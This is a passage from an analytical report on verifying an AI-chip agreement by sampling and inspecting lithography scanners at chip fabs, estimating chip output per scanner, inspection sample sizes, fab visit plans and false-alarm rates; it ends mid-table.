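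Measurements reveal less about the design. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes light sources that already count their laser pulses, because customers on the *OnPulse* maintenance plan are billed each month by the number of pulses. The plan also includes round-the-clock remote monitoring, according to Laser Focus World's *Cymer's OnPulse LaserLife program covers 900 installed lithography light sources*. EEJournal (2015) reports that a related tool, *SmartPulse*, lets a chipmaker monitor the light separately for each exposed field on a wafer. Giving inspectors access to the data is only a proposal. The designers built these features for billing and maintenance, and did not have to plan for a government that wanted to falsify the data.

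Inspectors would convert a pulse count into *wafer passes*, each one trip of one wafer through the scanner. Suppose one pass takes 30,000 pulses and a fab declares 150,000 passes a month for an immersion scanner. The counter should then advance by 4.5 billion pulses a month. At 275 wafers an hour, the lower figure that Fedasiuk and Torres give for a common model, the scanner would be exposing wafers about three-quarters of the time.

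The fab now adds an undeclared run of 1,000 wafers. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, a 7 nm chip has about a dozen critical layers that an immersion scanner must expose two to four times each, or 24 to 48 passes per wafer. At 30 passes per wafer, the run takes 30,000 passes, or four and a half days on one scanner. If each wafer has room for 60 large AI chips and only 20 percent of them work, the fab gets 12,000 working chips.

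If the fab runs all the extra passes on one scanner over three months, they come to 6.7 percent of the 450,000 declared passes. If the comparison between pulses and declared passes has a standard deviation of 2 percent, the three-standard-deviation rule sets the alarm at 6 percent, and inspectors have about a 63 percent chance of detecting the excess. If the fab divides the run among ten such scanners, the excess on each is only 0.7 percent, and the chance of an alarm on any of the ten falls to about 4 percent. Adding the ten counts together doesn't help, because the excess is still 0.7 percent of the total.

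Pulse totals could therefore reveal a scanner that spends much of its time on undeclared work, but hardly a small run in a large fab. Several other things could lower the identification probability:

- *Rework.* When a layer is out of position, the fab strips off the film and exposes the wafer again. If a fab reworks 2 percent of its 450,000 passes but declares 5 percent, it has hidden 13,500 passes, enough for 450 undeclared wafers.
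- *Idle time.* A fab that expects to be idle could declare production that never takes place, and fill the gap with undeclared wafers.
- *Substitution.* A fab could print the declared number of wafers with a different mask. The counter would then show exactly what it should.
- *Falsified or missing records.* The fab controls the computers that store the logs. An advertisement on Moov for a used dry scanner notes that the hard disk is not included, so a machine and its history can easily part company.

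Outside software may also change how a scanner behaves. Fedasiuk and Torres mention American restrictions on software that could unlock DUV machines for multi-patterning, and reports that Chinese engineers have continued to develop their own such software. An inspectorate therefore could not assume that a scanner's own log was accurate. It would want its own sealed counter on the light source, which might need the manufacturer's cooperation.

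Electricity meters offer a cruder check that does not depend on the scanner's software. ASML measures the power its newest systems draw in production, idle and sleep states, and calculates the energy used per wafer pass, which was 12.8 kilowatt-hours for its 2018 EUV model. With a sealed meter, inspectors could see when a scanner declared idle was running at full power, but not which chips it was printing.

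### What is known about misuse of exported scanners

The closest real case is China's use of immersion scanners for advanced chips. SMIC's 7 nm chips show that a fab can make advanced chips with these scanners, but it is much less clear how often anyone has broken a promise about a particular machine.

Many of the scanner exports to China were legal. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report on the Chinese chip industry by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that export rules barred sales of advanced DUV scanners only to specific Chinese companies. The United States put SMIC on its restricted list in 2020 but still granted licences to sell it chipmaking equipment. Fedasiuk and Torres write that the immersion scanners reached China legally and that their owners then upgraded them. Using such a machine to make 7 nm chips may have defeated the purpose of the controls without violating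 the terms of the sale.

In testimony to Congress, *Export Control Loopholes*, Ball (2025) said that the Netherlands allows exports of one immersion model to certain Chinese firms for older types of chip. He alleged that the machines are then stockpiled or "diverted to more advanced production lines", but did not identify a specific machine or fab. IAPS reports that Huawei has used networks of affiliated companies to get around restrictions on buyers. If a scanner stayed at an affiliate's declared address, an inspector checking its serial number would find nothing wrong, no matter who received the chips.

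Suppose a fab declares that it makes 10,000 wafers of older chips a month, with eight immersion passes each, so its scanners should record 80,000 passes. With those passes, it could instead secretly make 2,667 advanced wafers at 30 passes each. The pulse count would match the declaration, but the fab would use 7,333 fewer blank wafers than declared and ship fewer finished ones. To detect this, inspectors would have to compare the scanners' count with the number of wafers entering and leaving the fab. The operator could respond by buying extra blank wafers and scrapping them, but it would then need to explain the scrap.

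### A mailbox for a fab

To judge a fab's whole year from a few visits, inspectors would need the same three conditions as at a fuel plant. One of these, that every item be available for selection, is easy to meet for the scanners themselves because they stay in place for years. Inspectors would not need an agreed residence time, and a single visit could cover every scanner in the fab.

Committing the operator to its declarations before it learns of a visit requires a mailbox. A fab's version might contain the following:

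| What the fab declares | When |
|---|---|
| Position, serial number, model, software version and major parts of each scanner | Once, then on the day of any change |
| Planned removals and sales of scanners | 30 days ahead |
| Pulse count, wafer passes, rework and idle time for each scanner | Daily |
| Contents of each wafer carrier, with the product and the masks used | Daily |
| Blank wafers received and finished wafers shipped | Daily |

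Fabs would be reluctant to send the last three to an international body every day. They could keep the files and send only a *cryptographic hash* of each one, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters it. Inspectors would later pick some days at random, read those days' files on site and check that they matched the codes. This would commit the operator to its figures without revealing most of them. The operator could still commit to false figures, so inspectors would need an independent source to compare them with, such as their own counter.

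To find undeclared wafers, inspectors would have to choose carriers on the factory floor and check that the fab had declared them. Inspectors at a fuel plant do the reverse, choosing assemblies from the operator's list and checking that each is real. That method would miss undeclared wafers, which are not on any list.

This could work if inspectors came without warning. Suppose a fab starts 50,000 wafers a month and each takes three months to finish. At 25 wafers to a carrier, it has 6,000 declared carriers in process. The undeclared run adds 40. By the IAEA's formula, inspectors who check 104 randomly chosen carriers have a 50 percent chance of finding at least one of the 40. They would have to choose by storage position, because the fab could leave the undeclared carriers out of its database. If the fab had given those carriers false labels instead, inspectors would also have to examine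 the pattern on the wafers.

Preventing changes after inspectors arrive is the hardest condition to meet. A scanner that handles 275 wafers an hour finishes a carrier in under six minutes, and the operator can then change the mask and load a declared product. Inspectors at Westinghouse needed about three hours after arrival to identify the assemblies to check. In that time, a scanner could finish 33 carriers, and staff could take the 40 undeclared carriers out of the building. Inspectors would therefore have to record the counters and watch the exits as soon as they arrived, before choosing any samples.

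### How much notice could inspectors give?

The estimates below use the moving times and the invented production run. They apply only if a state eventually returns the missing scanner or part. If it never does, the evidence lasts until somebody checks.

| Violation and evidence | Persistence time | Time left after one day's notice |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanner missing or replaced by a dummy | 240 days | 239 days |
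| Immersion scanner missing or replaced by a dummy | 60 days | 59 days |
| Scanner without a major part | 14 days | 13 days |
| Undeclared wafers and mask on the scanner | 6 minutes per carrier | None |
| Undeclared wafers elsewhere in the fab | 90 days | None, if staff remove them |
| Mismatch in sealed counters or logs | As long as the records last | The same |

A day's notice makes almost no difference to a search for missing scanners. With or without it, one visit on a random day of the year has a 16 percent chance of falling within the 60 days when an immersion machine is missing. A surprise visit has a 25 percent chance of arriving while undeclared wafers are in the fab, but that chance drops to zero if the operator gets a day's notice and uses it to remove them. Even a surprise visit is unlikely to find a scanner processing undeclared wafers, because in the example with 1,000 wafers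 over three months, the scanner spends 5 percent of its time on the undeclared run.

Records that the operator cannot change would remove most of this difference. A sealed pulse counter would still show an excess months later, even if inspectors announced their visit in advance. Cameras at the loading doors would also record a scanner leaving, even if it returned before the next visit, provided that the footage was kept. The IAEA and similar bodies already use remote monitoring. AMC Insights (2026) found that institutional inspectors use it eight to nine times as much as countries that inspect each other directly. It recommends continuous monitoring as the main tool for AI agreements, with visits as a backstop. On visits to scanners, inspectors would also have to check that the counters were still sealed and connected to the right machines.

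## How many scanners would have to be checked each year?

The IAEA's sample-size formula requires a goal number, D, and nobody has set one for scanners. To get one, inspectors would divide the smallest number of undeclared AI chips that an agreement aims to detect by the number that one scanner could make in a year. Published data allow a rough estimate of a scanner's output. That smallest number of chips is a political choice, and plausible values range from a handful to tens of millions.

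### How many AI chips could one scanner make?

The calculation is

chips per year = wafers per hour × 8,760 × uptime ÷ exposures per wafer × chips per wafer × yield

Uptime is the share of the year's 8,760 hours in which the scanner is running.

Scanner speed is hard to pin down. ASML rates its main EUV production model at 220 wafers an hour, but its *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* product page gives that rating for a dose of 30 millijoules of light per square centimetre, and layers that need more light take longer. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2026 that an EUV scanner does roughly 75 wafers an hour and is up about 90 percent of the time. Higher doses and older, slower machines probably explain much of the gap. Published speeds also differ for the newest high-aperture models. ASML's annual report gives 175 wafers an hour, while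 Bits&Chips' *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year end* reports 135 in acceptance tests.

The number of EUV exposures per wafer has risen with each generation of chips. Van Gerven's *EUV needs a couple more years to fully mature* lists up to 4 EUV layers in the first version of TSMC's processes, up to 14 at 5 nm and more than 20 at 3 nm. TrendForce cites a report that Samsung uses 20 at 3 nm and will use a number in the high twenties at 2 nm. Patel also gives 20 for a 3 nm wafer, out of about 70 layers.

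SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5*, from 2021, projected 30–35 EUV exposures per wafer and calculated that ten scanners could support about 15,000 wafers a month. That works out to 62–72 exposures an hour for each scanner, including downtime, which is consistent with the 67.5 from Patel's newer figures. Both estimates come from the same firm, so the agreement is only a partial check.

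The largest chip that an EUV scanner can print in one exposure measures 26 by 33 mm, according to ASML. A 300 mm wafer has the area of 82 such chips, but the edge of the circle cuts through many of them and leaves about 60 whole ones. Chipmakers rarely publish yields, so the 60 percent used here is an assumption. One EUV scanner could then make

75 × 8,760 × 0.9 ÷ 20 × 60 × 0.6 = 1.06 million chips a year

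A "chip" here is a single piece of silicon. Nvidia's B200 processor joins two of them, so the same silicon would make only about half a million B200s.

The central case for immersion scanners uses the same assumptions as the invented production run at a declared fab: 275 wafers an hour for three-quarters of the time, 30 immersion exposures per wafer and a 20 percent yield. This gives about 720,000 chips a year per scanner. ASML (2015) announced the 275-wafer speed for a model that is now more than ten years old, and ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* page lists 330 wafers an hour for a newer one.

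The table shows how far the results move with less and more favourable assumptions. All cases use 60 chips per wafer.

| Case | Wafers per hour | Uptime | Exposures per wafer | Yield | Working chips per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV, low | 75 | 75% | 35 | 30% | 250,000 |
| EUV, central | 75 | 90% | 20 | 60% | 1.1 million |
| EUV, high | 220 | 90% | 20 | 60% | 3.1 million |
| Immersion, low | 110 | 75% | 48 | 20% | 180,000 |
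| Immersion, central | 275 | 75% | 30 | 20% | 720,000 |
| Immersion, high | 330 | 90% | 30 | 20% | 1.0 million |

The low uptime for EUV is the average that AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* reported in 2019, when upgrades still took up much of the machines' time. The low speed for immersion is based on the assumption that these scanners, like EUV ones, reach only a third of their rated speed in practice.

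The number of immersion exposures is the least certain input, but only a very large error in it would change the conclusion. TechRadar's *The future of leading-edge chips according to TSMC* counts 81 masks for TSMC's entire 5 nm process. Even if every wafer needed 81 immersion exposures, one immersion scanner could produce about 270,000 chips a year in the central case.

### What else would a state need?

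These figures are upper limits for a state that has only the scanner. If another step, such as depositing material, etching or implanting ions, is slower than the scanner, that step limits the output. A secret fab that lacked the machine for any of these steps would make no chips.

An EUV scanner has to work alongside DUV scanners, which by Patel's figures expose about 50 of the 70 layers on a 3 nm wafer. Keeping up with one EUV scanner would take about 1.5 million DUV exposures a year, fewer than a single immersion scanner makes in the central case. But a state would want at least one immersion scanner and one dry scanner, because using an immersion scanner for the coarse layers would waste much of its time.

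Memory may be a bigger obstacle. Patel estimates that building enough of Nvidia's next AI systems to draw a gigawatt of power requires 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 wafers of memory. A state with one hidden scanner and no supply of memory would produce processors that it could not use.

A declared fab that secretly prints extra chips already has most of this equipment, so the estimates fit misuse better than removal. They are probably much too high for a scanner moved to a new secret fab, at least in the first year.

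### How many missing scanners would matter?

The proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At a 60 percent yield, one wafer holds 36 working chips, so a single undeclared wafer would exceed that limit. Three wafers would supply enough chips to break the proposal's ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP within a year. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and if a training run uses 40 percent of that, 80 H100s would reach the limit in a year.

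A goal of 10,000 chips is less strict. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald chose that figure in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, because a large AI training cluster needed about that many chips at the time. An EUV scanner could expose the wafers for 10,000 chips in three and a half days and an immersion scanner in five, although finishing the wafers would then take months. Even in the low cases, exposing them would take 15 days on the EUV scanner and 20 on the immersion scanner.

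Only goals as large as a leading AI company's entire computing fleet would require several scanners. According to Patel, OpenAI ended 2025 with about 2 gigawatts, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were heading for about 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt and 36 working chips per wafer, 2 gigawatts is about 4 million chips and 10 gigawatts is about 20 million.

Immersion scanners make weaker chips, so a state would need more of them. In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel put Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip, at about a third of the speed of a recent one at the same numerical precision. Dylan Patel replied that the real gap is much larger, because a model runs on hundreds of chips and loses time whenever data pass between them. A third is the cautious assumption for inspectors, since it gives a smaller D and therefore a larger sample. Expressed in modern chips, the goal numbers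 are:

| Goal amount | EUV scanners (D) | Immersion scanners (D) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 1 | 1 |
| 100,000 chips | 1 | 1 |
| 1 million chips | 1 | 5 |
| 4 million chips (about 2 gigawatts) | 4 | 17 |
| 20 million chips (about 10 gigawatts) | 19 | 84 |

These numbers count only the processors. Memory and supporting chips also require EUV exposures, and Patel puts the total at three and a half scanners per gigawatt. A state that had to make all of these chips itself would need 7 EUV scanners for 2 gigawatts and 35 for 10.

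For EUV, D should therefore be 1. A larger value would make sense only if the parties would accept a million undeclared chips a year. For immersion scanners, a D between 1 and 5 is defensible, depending on whether the parties worry about 100,000 modern chips or a million. A D in the dozens would be reasonable only if the agreement tolerated almost any undeclared project smaller than OpenAI.

Older DUV machines don't fit this calculation, because no number of them could print the critical layers of an AI chip. Losing track of one would matter little, and a state could probably buy a replacement on the used market. If an agreement covered them, a D of 10 would be reasonable but arbitrary.

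D also can't be smaller than 1, even where a fraction of a scanner's yearly output would be enough. A scanner could make 10,000 undeclared chips in a few days, and inspectors who only confirmed once a year that scanners were still in place would miss this, however many they checked. The sample sizes below are therefore for detecting scanners that are missing, replaced or stripped, and the smaller goals depend on counters and production records.

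### Sample sizes for each class

Using the central fleet estimates, the IAEA formula gives these numbers of checks per year:

| Class and fleet | Goal number (D) | 20% detection | 50% detection | 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV (400) | 1 | 80 | 200 | 360 |
| EUV (400) | 5 | 18 | 52 | 148 |
| EUV (400) | 10 | 9 | 27 | 83 |
| Immersion DUV (1,600) | 1 | 320 | 800 | 1,440 |
| Immersion DUV (1,600) | 5 | 70 | 208 | 591 |
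| Immersion DUV (1,600) | 10 | 36 | 108 | 330 |
| Older DUV (6,000) | 1 | 1,200 | 3,000 | 5,400 |
| Older DUV (6,000) | 5 | 262 | 777 | 2,215 |
| Older DUV (6,000) | 10 | 133 | 402 | 1,235 |

The table assumes that a check always recognises a defect and that a scanner, once missing, stays missing until inspectors look for it.

Sampling is hardly worthwhile for EUV scanners. With D at 1, a 90 percent chance of detection requires checking 360 of 400 machines, and an inspectorate that checked that many might as well check the other 40 and eliminate sampling error. Patel estimates the fleet at only 250 to 300 machines. With 300 machines, detection probabilities of 20, 50 and 90 percent would require 60, 150 and 270 checks.

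For immersion scanners, the choice of D matters more than the size of the fleet. As the fleet size increases across its plausible range of 1,300–2,100 machines, the number of checks needed for 90 percent detection with D = 5 rises from 480 to 775. Lowering D from 5 to 1 raises the number of checks from 591 to 1,440. Negotiators' decision about how many missing scanners to tolerate might therefore affect the inspectors' workload more than their estimate of how many scanners China has.

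A plausible plan would be to check all 400 EUV scanners and 591 randomly chosen immersion machines each year. That is 991 checks, or about half the combined fleet. Fist and Grunewald report that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, carried out about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021 on goods of all kinds. A scheme of this size is not outlandish, though the number of trips would depend on how the scanners are spread across fabs.

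With D at 10, a 90 percent detection probability for older DUV machines would take 1,235 checks a year, more than the EUV and immersion checks combined. The fleet estimate is so uncertain that the true number could be anywhere from 823 to 2,057. A 20 percent detection probability would take only 133 checks, and since these machines matter least, that is probably as much effort as is justified.

### Why sampling is so much cheaper for chips

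Fist and Grunewald's proposal for AI chips is the most similar published proposal to a sampling scheme for scanners. BIS would keep a register of exported AI chips and draw random serial numbers from it every two weeks. The owners would then have to mail those chips to a regional American office, with a deadline short enough to make it hard to bring a smuggled chip back from China in time. Staff there would check the serial number, look for tampering, use the parcel's receipts to see where it came from, and return the chip within a day or two.

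To find the number of inspections, they use

ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N/S)

where S is the number of chips on the register, N the smallest number of diverted chips to detect and p the required confidence. If 10,000 chips out of a million are missing, one draw has a 99 percent chance of picking a chip that is where it should be. After 229 draws, the chance of having missed all 10,000 is 0.99^229, or about 10 percent. The IAEA formula gives 231, so the two methods are practically the same at this scale.

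Fist and Grunewald wanted this level of confidence for any six-month period, so they doubled the number to about 460 chips a year, which they round to one chip in 2,000. If the parties wanted to learn of a lost scanner within six months, inspectors would likewise have to draw a full sample every half-year, and the 591 checks of immersion machines would become 1,182 a year.

What makes the chip scheme so cheap is the size of the diversion it looks for, which is 1 percent of the stock. Looking for 1 percent of the scanners takes about as many checks, but the consequences of missing it are very different:

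| What inspectors want to detect | Share missing | Checks for 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 of 1 million chips | 1% | 229 |
| 60 of 6,000 scanners | 1% | 226 |
| 20 of 2,000 scanners | 1% | 218 |
| 1 of 2,000 scanners | 0.05% | 1,800 |
| 1 of 1 million chips | 0.0001% | 900,000 |

A threshold of 1 percent could be acceptable for chips, but it is probably too high for scanners. Missing 10,000 chips would mean missing one cluster that was large by 2023 standards. If the 20 scanners were all EUV machines, they could make about 21 million chips a year, enough for some 2,000 such clusters.

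Even for chips, the small number of inspections depends on a fairly generous threshold. Fist and Grunewald write that, ideally, no more than tens or hundreds of chips would reach China each year. To detect the diversion of 100 chips in a million with 90 percent confidence, BIS would need about 23,000 inspections every six months, or 46,000 a year. They designed their full programme for 30,000 a year.

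Chip and scanner inspections also have different cost structures. A single chip inspection would cost about $200, and most of the chip program's estimated $11 million a year would go on salaries for 33 staff. Increasing the number of inspections from 500 to 5,000 would add only $0.9 million. Unlike a chip, a scanner can't be mailed to an inspector, so each check requires an inspector in a fab.

Fist and Grunewald suggest inspecting trusted cloud companies less often than riskier buyers. This could save effort with scanners too, but states would have to agree on which fabs to trust, and they might be reluctant to sign an agreement that treated them unequally.

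CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, though the figure could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. If those 140,000 had been on a register of a million chips, 16 random inspections would have had a 90 percent chance of picking at least one smuggled chip. With ten million chips on the register, the same chance would have required 164 inspections. Sampling can easily detect losses of this size, but BIS had no register to sample from. The paper again recommends creating a way to track chips after export.

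That paper's six main recommendations do not include random inspection. One of them is software that would let owners prove their chips are not in China, which could cover every chip without anyone having to post anything. ASML's remote connection might serve a similar purpose for EUV scanners, if an inspectorate could trust it.

### What if inspectors fail to recognise a defect?

The sample sizes so far assume perfect checks. To compensate for imperfect ones, inspectors have to divide the sample size by the identification probability, which works only while there are enough scanners left to check. For the 1,600 immersion scanners and 90 percent detection, the numbers are:

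| Identification probability | D = 1 | D = 5 | D = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,440 | 591 | 330 |
| 90% | 1,600 | 657 | 366 |
| 80% | Impossible (at most 80%) | 739 | 412 |
| 50% | Impossible (at most 50%) | 1,181 | 659 |

A larger D gives inspectors several chances to find something, which can make up for mediocre checks. When only one scanner matters, the detection probability can't exceed the probability that the check of that scanner succeeds, even if inspectors examine the whole fleet.

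Inspectors could check each selected scanner twice. If each check detects a defect 80 percent of the time and the two checks are independent, at least one will detect it 96 percent of the time. Inspectors would then need to examine 1,500 of the 1,600 immersion scanners, for a total of 3,000 checks. To be independent, the second check would have to be of a different kind, such as measuring a printed wafer after reading the serial plate.

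An inspector would almost certainly notice a missing scanner, because the machines are the size of a bus. A printing test may be needed to expose dummies and stripped scanners. At the assumed downtime cost of €2,000 a minute, 591 hour-long tests would cost fabs €71 million a year.

Misuse, however, could go unnoticed even if inspectors checked the pulse counts of every scanner in the world. In the earlier example of 1,000 undeclared wafers, such checks would give them at best a 63 percent chance of noticing the excess.

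### How many false alarms would inspectors cause?

Checks can also go wrong in the other direction. If 1 percent of the checks on properly declared scanners wrongly indicate a defect, which is the example rate in the IAEA's glossary, the expected numbers are:

| Plan | Checks | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Every EUV scanner | 400 | 4 |
| Immersion, D = 5, 90% detection | 591 | 6 |
| Older DUV, D = 10, 90% detection | 1,235 | 12 |
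| Every EUV and immersion scanner | 2,000 | 20 |

If a state had removed 10 of the 6,000 older machines, a sample of 1,235 would on average include two of the missing machines and produce 12 false alarms. Only one alarm in seven would be genuine, and in a year when nobody cheated, all of them would be false. If a single EUV scanner were missing, inspectors would get about four false alarms and one real one.

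A 1 percent false alarm rate may be too pessimistic for simple checks. According to the IAEA's glossary, planners often assume that an attributes test makes no errors. Reading a serial number is nearly error-free, apart from copying mistakes. False alarms are more likely when inspectors compare parts lists or pulse counts. An inspectorate could start by checking serial numbers everywhere and make these more delicate comparisons on fewer machines.

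It could also check again before accusing anyone. If a second, independent check also has a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the 12 false alarms a year would fall to about one every eight years. But a real defect would also go undetected whenever the second check missed it, so the second check should be the better one, such as a printing test after a suspicious parts list.

Some checks would be inconclusive because the scanner was out of service. If scanners are up 90 percent of the time, about 59 of the 591 immersion machines in the sample would be unable to print when inspectors arrived. An operator could also easily claim that a scanner with no lens was down for repairs. Inspectors would therefore have to return to every machine that was out of service, which would raise the number of checks above the formula's result.

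## How many fabs would have to be visited?

Inspectors' workload depends more on how many fabs they visit than on how many scanners they check. Suppose 300 fabs had 20 scanners each, or 6,000 in all. By the IAEA's formula, inspectors would need to check 402 scanners for a 50 percent chance of detecting ten missing machines. The chance that a random sample would include none of a given fab's 20 scanners is about (1 − 402/6,000)^20, or 25 percent. Inspectors would therefore have to visit about 225 fabs, checking fewer than two scanners at each on average.

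The result is similar for the estimated real fleet. One plausible plan was to check all 400 EUV scanners and 591 of the 1,600 immersion machines each year, about half the fleet. If the EUV scanners are in 30 large fabs and the other 170 fabs have about six immersion machines each, inspectors would have to visit about 189 of the 200 fabs. Those fabs would contain about 1,930 scanners, including the 991 to be checked.

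New machines add more to the number of checks than to the travel. ASML shipped 179 EUV and immersion scanners in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, equal to about 9 percent of the estimated fleet. If they all went to fabs that already had such scanners, inspectors would still have 200 places to visit.

### A few machines at most fabs, or every machine at a few

Checking every scanner in a fab may take little extra effort once inspectors are inside. Suppose each visit costs four person-days for travel, entry and paperwork (two inspectors for two days), and reading a serial plate takes 15 minutes. For the 300 fabs with 20 scanners each, three plans compare as follows:

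| Plan | Visits | Person-days | Detection, one scanner missing | Ten missing from one fab | Ten missing from ten fabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 402 scanners drawn from the whole fleet | 225 | 913 | 7% | 50% | 50% |
| Every scanner at 20 random fabs | 20 | 93 | 7% | 7% | 50% |
| Every scanner at 225 random fabs | 225 | 1,041 | 75% | 75% | Over 99% |

Checking every scanner at the 225 fabs takes only 14 percent more effort than checking 402 scanners there, and it raises the chance of detecting a single missing scanner from 7 to 75 percent. Without extra effort, the 913 person-days would be enough to check every scanner at 197 fabs. The chance of detection would then be 66 percent, however many scanners were missing from one fab.

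The 20-fab plan requires few visits, but the 50 percent chance of detection in the last column assumes that the violator takes each of the ten machines from a different fab. If all ten came from one fab, inspectors would have a 93 percent chance of missing it.

Longer checks weaken the case for examining every scanner at each fab visited. If each check took an hour, the effort needed for the fleet-wide sample would cover complete checks at only 146 fabs, giving a 49 percent chance of visiting the right one. Hour-long printing tests on all 4,500 scanners at 225 fabs would also cost their operators €540 million at the downtime rate assumed earlier, compared with €48 million for 402 tests.

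Inspectors could avoid most of that cost by counting every scanner and testing only a few. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* describes much the same procedure for AI chips: visit a data centre at random, check that the number of servers is right, and inspect a few of them more closely. The inspectors have to choose the machines themselves. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes a version in which they name the identifiers of the chips they want to see and the operator has to provide access.

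Inspectors who counted machines by their labels would be easy to fool. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the charges, inspectors were shown non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China, with the manufacturer's labels and copied serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of the people they meet against a list submitted beforehand, check the stickers for tampering, and make sure that the equipment works.

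The last of these checks is easy for any scanner that is exposing wafers when inspectors arrive. In a fab with 20 scanners, two might be out of service on a given day. Inspectors could spend their time on those two, since an operator would have to pass off a dummy as a machine under repair. If they instead tested two scanners chosen at random from all 20, they would have only a 10 percent chance of testing a given dummy.

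### Why a violator would stay in one fab

Suppose inspectors can afford 60 visits a year, draw the fabs at random from the 300 and recognise any violation they come across. If a state has broken the rules at v fabs, the chance that inspectors visit at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − 60/300)^v

The IAEA's sampling calculation, applied to fabs instead of items, gives 20 percent for one fab, 36 percent for two and about 67 percent for five.

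A violator has little reason to use five fabs. One EUV scanner could print about a million chips a year in the central estimate, so a state would rarely need machines from several fabs. A fab that prints undeclared chips can also divide them among its own scanners, which keeps the excess on each pulse counter small without involving another site. At each additional fab, more managers and engineers would have to keep the secret.

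The goal number for fabs is therefore 1, even if the parties agree to look only for losses of five or more scanners. Inspectors would then have to visit nine out of ten fabs to have a 90 percent chance of detection.

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, found the same effect in a search for undeclared AI chips that developers hide at American commercial and industrial sites that already use a lot of electricity. Parshall calculated how many random site visits a year would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one hidden group of chips within two years. Inspectors need 77 visits a year if the violator has 12 groups of 2,048 chips, each at a different site, and 329 if there is only one such group. The IAEA's formula gives the same two figures for a list of 693 possible sites.

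In Parshall's setting, though, a violator can also gain by splitting its chips into smaller groups. Smaller groups use less electricity, so many more sites could conceal them. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take one group of 2,048 chips or about 131 groups of 16. About 235,000 sites could hide a group of 16, so inspectors would need about 2,650 visits a year instead of 329. If small groups could also hide at much larger sites, the number of visits would rise to about 6,750.

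A violator has no such choice with scanners, because a scanner can't be divided into 131 smaller ones. The list of declared fabs has about 200 entries whatever the violator does, and spreading a violation across more of them only gives inspectors more chances to find it. This makes violations involving declared scanners far easier to detect than hidden chips. A violation at a single fab is still the hardest to catch, but the list is short enough for inspectors to visit most of it.

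### What if every fab needs its own result?

Member states expect the IAEA to report on each site, and the parties to an AI agreement might want the same. Inspectors would then have to apply the formula separately inside every fab. With D = 1 and 20 scanners in each of 300 fabs, the numbers are:

| Detection probability in each fab | Checks per fab | Checks in all 300 fabs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 1,200 |
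| 50% | 10 | 3,000 |
| 90% | 18 | 5,400 |

The original sample of 402 was so much smaller because it looked for ten missing machines anywhere in the world.

For the estimated fleet, rounding up removes most of the benefit of sampling. A 90 percent plan would check 30 of the 33 scanners in each large fab. In a small fab with six scanners, 90 percent is 5.4, so inspectors would have to check all six. In total, they would check 1,920 of the 2,000 scanners.

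### When the evidence lasts only three months

Inspectors can visit the right fab and still miss the misuse because of when they come. Suppose one of the 300 fabs prints undeclared chips for 90 days and leaves no trace afterwards. If inspectors visit 60 fabs once each during the year and always recognize misuse that is under way, their chance of detecting it is 60/300 × 90/365, or about 5 percent. If sealed records preserve the evidence for a full year after the misuse, 60 such visits in that year have a 20 percent chance of including the fab.

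Records help much less if inspectors can't interpret them. A pulse count with a 63 percent chance of triggering an alarm, as in the earlier example, would reduce the 20 percent to about 13 percent.

Repeated visits would also help. Under the timing formula for random interim inspections, four visits to the offending fab on independent dates would have a 68 percent chance of catching the 90-day violation. But inspectors do not know which fab that is, and visiting each of 300 fabs four times would take 1,200 trips.

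With only 60 trips, inspectors would do better to visit 60 fabs once each than 15 fabs four times each. The chance of detection would be 4.9 percent with single visits, compared with about 3.4 percent (5 percent of 68 percent) with four visits per fab. A second visit to the same fab adds less than a first visit to another because both may fall within the same 90 days. Inspectors should still keep a second visit possible at every fab, because otherwise a fab visited in February could print anything from March to December without risking another inspection.

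To have a 50 percent chance of detecting the 90-day violation, inspectors would need to make about 843 trips a year, or almost three per fab, if they drew a fab and a date independently for each trip. Sealed counters and cameras that kept a readable record for a year would cut the number to 150, so an inspectorate with a limited travel budget might gain more from better instruments than from more inspectors.

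### The estimated fleet, year after year

The estimated fleet is spread over 200 fabs instead of 300, or about 1,400 sites if it includes older DUV machines. With 60 visits a year and perfect recognition, the chances of detection in one year are:

| Violation | 300 fabs | 200 fabs | 1,400 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fab, evidence lasts all year | 20% | 30% | 4% |
| Five fabs, evidence lasts all year | 67% | 83% | 20% |
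| One fab, evidence lasts 90 days | 5% | 7% | 1% |

The number of fabs is uncertain, plausibly between 150 and 350. Across that range, the 30 percent in the middle column could be anywhere from 17 to 40 percent. An inspectorate would soon know the number, since it would start with a register of declared fabs.

Adding older machines would make the programme much weaker unless its budget also grew, because most of the 60 visits would go to the factories that matter least. If the parties wanted to cover the older machines, they should hold a separate draw for them, with its own budget and a lower target.

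A violation that continues gives inspectors another chance every year. For the 200 fabs and 60 visits, the cumulative chances of detection are:

| Violation and method | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
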